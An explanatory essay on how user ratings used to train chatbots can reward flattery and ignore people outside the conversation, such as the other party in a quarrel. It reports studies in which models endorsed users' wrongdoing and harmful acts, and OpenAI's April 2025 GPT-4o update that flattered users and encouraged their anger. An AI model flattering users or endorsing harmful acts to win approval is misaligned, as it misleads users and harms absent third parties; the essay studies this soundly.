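Suppose a man asks whether he was wrong to skip his sister's wedding because he disliked the seating plan. A flattering answer scores 0.9 for user approval and 0.4 for everything else, while a candid answer scores 0.6 for both. If user approval has a weight of *w* and everything else has a weight of 1 − *w*, the flattering answer's total is

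0.9*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*) = 0.4 + 0.5*w*

With these invented figures, the candid answer's total is always 0.6, and the flattering answer scores higher once *w*, the weight on user approval, exceeds 0.4. Raising *w* from 0.35 to 0.45 would be enough to make training favor flattery, even if nobody changed their mind about either answer.

Before releasing a promising new model, OpenAI also gives it to a small number of users and considers their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how much they use it.

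User feedback can improve a chatbot. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, note that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' reports of false answers, along with other data, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less likely to invent facts.

### Who uses chatbots

The United Nations agency for digital technologies estimates that 6.3 billion people are online and 2 billion are not (ITU, 2026). In high-income countries, 93 percent of people use the internet, compared with 32 percent in low-income countries, according to *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*, a Xinhua report on the same figures (王, 2026). The gap between men and women is much smaller, with 79 percent of men and 74 percent of women online.

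The chatbot user base has broadened quickly among people who are online. Most active users on ChatGPT's consumer plans now use languages other than English, and growth has been fastest in Africa and Asia (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English*). In the United States, men and women are about equally likely to use chatbots, though men use them more often (Park, 2026, *The Gender Gap in AI*).

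OpenAI also publishes figures based on a million consumer requests a month. In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, Rijo (2026) found that people with typically feminine first names sent 51.8 percent of the requests in September 2026, up from 42.2 percent in July 2024. First names are a rough guide to gender, and the figures count requests rather than people. They also leave out business accounts and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data. Still, they give little reason to think that women as a whole are missing from ChatGPT's feedback.

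The table shows how older adults compare with younger ones in a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, from Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026).

| Age | Ever use chatbots | Use them daily |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 31% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 34% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 19% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 7% |

In OpenAI's figures, people aged 65 and over sent 2.7 percent of requests, three times their share in July 2024. If every age group rated the same share of the answers it received, people 65 and over would give only about 27 of every thousand ratings. The users who rate answers about whether to move a forgetful father into a care home may therefore underrepresent old people almost as badly as InstructGPT's annotators did.

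Many nonusers avoid chatbots by choice, unlike enslaved people, who were denied the vote. About half of US adults never use a chatbot. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that six in ten of these nonusers give lack of interest as a major reason, while fewer than a third say they don't know how. Others cite worries about privacy and accuracy. Developers would want to hear these concerns, but people who avoid chatbots because they distrust the answers don't receive any to rate.

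Other people can't give feedback because they don't have access to the chatbot. OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, and many prisons keep inmates off the internet. There are good reasons for an age limit, and a toddler's ratings wouldn't be very informative. But the answers can affect both groups, because parents ask chatbots how to punish small children and prison staff can ask how to handle a complaint about food. The prisoner who told Chamberlain about the boiled eggs would probably have had no way to rate the answer.

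### Who clicks

Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 people in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. They recruited through social media, online forums and Prolific, where they first asked people whether they used chatbots and gave feedback. More than three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and 63 percent were men.

In the survey, 76 percent of respondents had used the thumbs buttons, 63 percent had compared a regenerated answer with the original, and 29 percent had written comments. These percentages are far too high to apply to all users, because the researchers sought out people who gave feedback.

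Cooper and Zafiroglu found that demographic groups, including those defined by gender and age, generally gave each kind of feedback at similar rates. The exception was region, which had a moderate association with written comments. Experience was more consistently associated with feedback. Daily users were more likely to click the thumbs buttons, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments.

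This is weak evidence that demographics don't matter. The survey selected people who give feedback, so it can compare how different raters do so but can't show which users become raters. If older users rarely rate answers, the screening would have removed most of them, and the few who remained might behave much like younger raters. Only about 118 respondents were 35 or older. Finding out who becomes a rater would require the company's own records or a survey that didn't select people for giving feedback. The views of users who don't give feedback are unknown, as are those of the Massachusetts women who didn't vote in 1895.

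Even if everyone were equally willing to rate answers, frequent users would supply most of the ratings. Someone who uses a chatbot every day and rates an answer on half of those days contributes about 180 ratings a year, while someone who uses it once a month and rates half the time contributes six. Unless the developer limits how many ratings it takes from each person, the daily user has 30 times as much influence. This widens the age gap, since Americans in their thirties and forties are about five times as likely as those over 65 to use chatbots daily.

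The buttons also limit what raters can tell a company. At the time of the survey, users rated answers alone and couldn't revise a rating after thinking it over or talking to someone. The buttons therefore gave them no way to work out an objection together, as the women in Fricker's example did. When Cooper and Zafiroglu asked the 152 people who had written comments for their main reason, social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed answers. Most wanted to contribute to AI development, comment on their own use of ChatGPT, report faults or suggest features. Users focused on performance even though OpenAI had asked for reports of harm when it launched ChatGPT and had run a competition for them.

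### The other person in a quarrel

An answer can also affect someone who isn't in the conversation. If the chatbot tells the man who skipped the wedding that he was right to protect his boundaries, he may click thumbs-up. His sister probably doesn't know that he asked. She doesn't see the answer and can't rate it, because the button appears only in his chat.

She could open her own account and describe the wedding, but she would get a different answer, based on her version of events, and might well be pleased with it. The company would then have two thumbs-up ratings and no complaint, although each sibling might have objected strongly to what the other was told.

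Recruiting more users can't solve this. If everyone on Earth used the chatbot and rated every answer they received, the sister still wouldn't have rated the answers her brother received. She is missing because of her role in one conversation, not because of her age, sex or country.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured sycophancy, which they define as excessive agreement or flattery, in 11 language models. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did.

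Cheng and colleagues used three sets of material. The first contained 3,027 requests for advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writers in 51 percent of cases. The third contained 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as adding a former supervisor's signature to a document. When the models took a clear position, they endorsed 47 percent of these acts.

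Reddit users are not a representative sample, but the result held when the researchers used crowdworkers' judgments instead. Both groups also saw only one side of each dispute, so the true error rate could be higher or lower.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in the wrong in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares participants who got flattering replies with those who got critical ones.

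| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labeled human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The effects were smallest for real quarrels, which are the best guide to ordinary use. Participants in these quarrels already knew the other person and had had time to form a view, but one conversation still changed how willing they were to apologize or behave differently. In letters to the other person, 75 percent of participants who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received flattery. Flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

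Despite this, participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher for quality. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were 13 percent more inclined to return to it. Training on these ratings would reward the replies that made an apology less likely.

Cheng and colleagues think that training for user satisfaction has probably already made models more flattering, but they didn't train any models on users' ratings to test this. Seven of the 11 models they studied were open-weight, and the developers of those models may have had few ratings from users. Paid annotators and the original training text could therefore account for much of the flattery.

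### Flattery compared with neutrality

Cheng and colleagues compared flattering replies with critical ones but had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. It is therefore unclear whether flattery made participants less willing to apologize or criticism made them more willing.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier study, compared flattering chatbots with neutral ones. In an extra experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. This weakens the claim that flattery turns users against the people they quarrel with. It does not contradict the earlier results,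 because someone can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more, but some of the difference in willingness to apologize may well have come from the criticism.

The distinction matters less to the sister than to a psychologist. Either way, a critical answer would give her a better chance of an apology, and her brother would probably rate it lower.

Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging. Of these people, 54.6 percent said they would most like to keep talking to the flattering one, compared with about a third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who picked the challenging one were more likely to praise its objectivity. A company that followed the majority would give everyone the flattering version, although 45 percent of participants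 preferred one of the other two.

Another part of the research was a three-week study of 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with one of the chatbots every other day. By the end, those with the flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they didn't spend less time with other people. The friends and relatives who may have seemed less satisfying by comparison gave no ratings.

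More flattery doesn't always raise users' ratings of a chatbot. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave people one of four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini: the ordinary model, one that put accuracy first, one instructed to be mildly agreeable, and one instructed to be extremely agreeable. About 200 people discussed political topics such as a four-day workweek, and another 198 got feedback on emails. Participants rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but did not rate the two flattering versions significantly above the ordinary one.

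The ordinary model was already quite agreeable. On one standard test, it agreed with users' stated opinions 71.7 percent of the time, compared with 54.8 percent for the accuracy-first version. When simulated users repeatedly pushed back on factual answers, its accuracy was 59.6 percent, compared with 81.9 percent for the accuracy-first version. Ratings like these would discourage a developer from making the model more candid but would not necessarily encourage more flattery. However, each study had only about 50 people per version and could easily have missed a modest preference for the flattering versions.

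One of the emails complained to a property manager about noisy upstairs neighbors. Naveed and Fain measured how satisfied the writers were and how good the emails were, but not whether the neighbors would have thought the complaint fair.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively, though OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle.

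The update included the new signal from thumbs ratings, changes to memory, and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial separately. In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. It added that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had likely amplified the problem.

Users' approval also affected OpenAI's decision to release the model. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery at that stage, and it released the model based on the users' response.

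OpenAI's account is good evidence that a widely used chatbot was trained partly on ratings from ordinary users, and that users can approve of a model its developer soon regrets releasing. The company knew what had changed and had little to gain from admitting the mistake. The account doesn't establish how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because OpenAI published no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without them, and it blamed the combination of changes rather than any one of them.

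OpenAI didn't publish who had clicked, so the episode also isn't evidence that the ratings underrepresented women, old people or any other demographic group. A representative sample of users might have liked the flattery just as much. The episode is more relevant to people like the sister, because a chatbot that encourages a user's anger may be encouraging anger at someone else. But OpenAI didn't report how the update affected anyone other than users.

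### Whether users speak up for others

Users sometimes consider other people's interests when they rate answers. Someone who asks how to compliment a blind colleague presumably wants to be kind, and she may mark down an answer that would embarrass him. Similarly, white Britons signed petitions against the slave trade though they were not its victims. Some of the people Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed thought reports of harmful or biased answers were among the most useful feedback.

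A user can best stand in for the other person when she cares about that person and can recognize the harm. The user with the blind colleague cares about her colleague, but she will approve of a condescending remark if she doesn't know it is condescending. In a quarrel, the user may know how the other person feels and have a motive to ignore it. The brother is therefore a poor stand-in for his sister on the question he asked.

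A sister whose brother consults a chatbot about her may consult it about him next month, and if it flatters everyone equally, neither gains a lasting advantage. But a toddler or a mother with dementia can't consult it about the father or son who asked about them. These cases are closer to Virginia's ban on Black testimony against white people. Proxies could judge the answers on their behalf, though with the problems that proxies bring.

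Developers can also give users' ratings less weight. After April 2025, OpenAI promised two safeguards, adding tests for flattery and blocking releases over worrying behavior even when users seemed happy with a model.

But giving the brother's rating less weight doesn't add a rating from his sister. Even without user ratings, the remaining judges might favor the person asking, as OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to do when they labeled training data. A company that ignored its users altogether would also lose useful warnings about false answers.

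A better approach is to get evidence about the missing side elsewhere. Naveed and Fain used a test in which a model judges the same quarrel twice, once as each party would tell it. If the model tells both people that they did nothing wrong, it is probably agreeing with whoever is asking. A developer can run this test on thousands of quarrels without finding any of the people involved.

The test can't detect answers that are consistently unfair to the same party. To detect those, researchers could recruit pairs of siblings, housemates or coworkers who had recently quarreled. One would ask a chatbot for advice, and both would rate the answer separately. If the person who didn't ask gave much lower ratings, the difference would show how much thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users leave out. But both people would have to agree to take part, so the study would probably exclude the worst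 quarrels.
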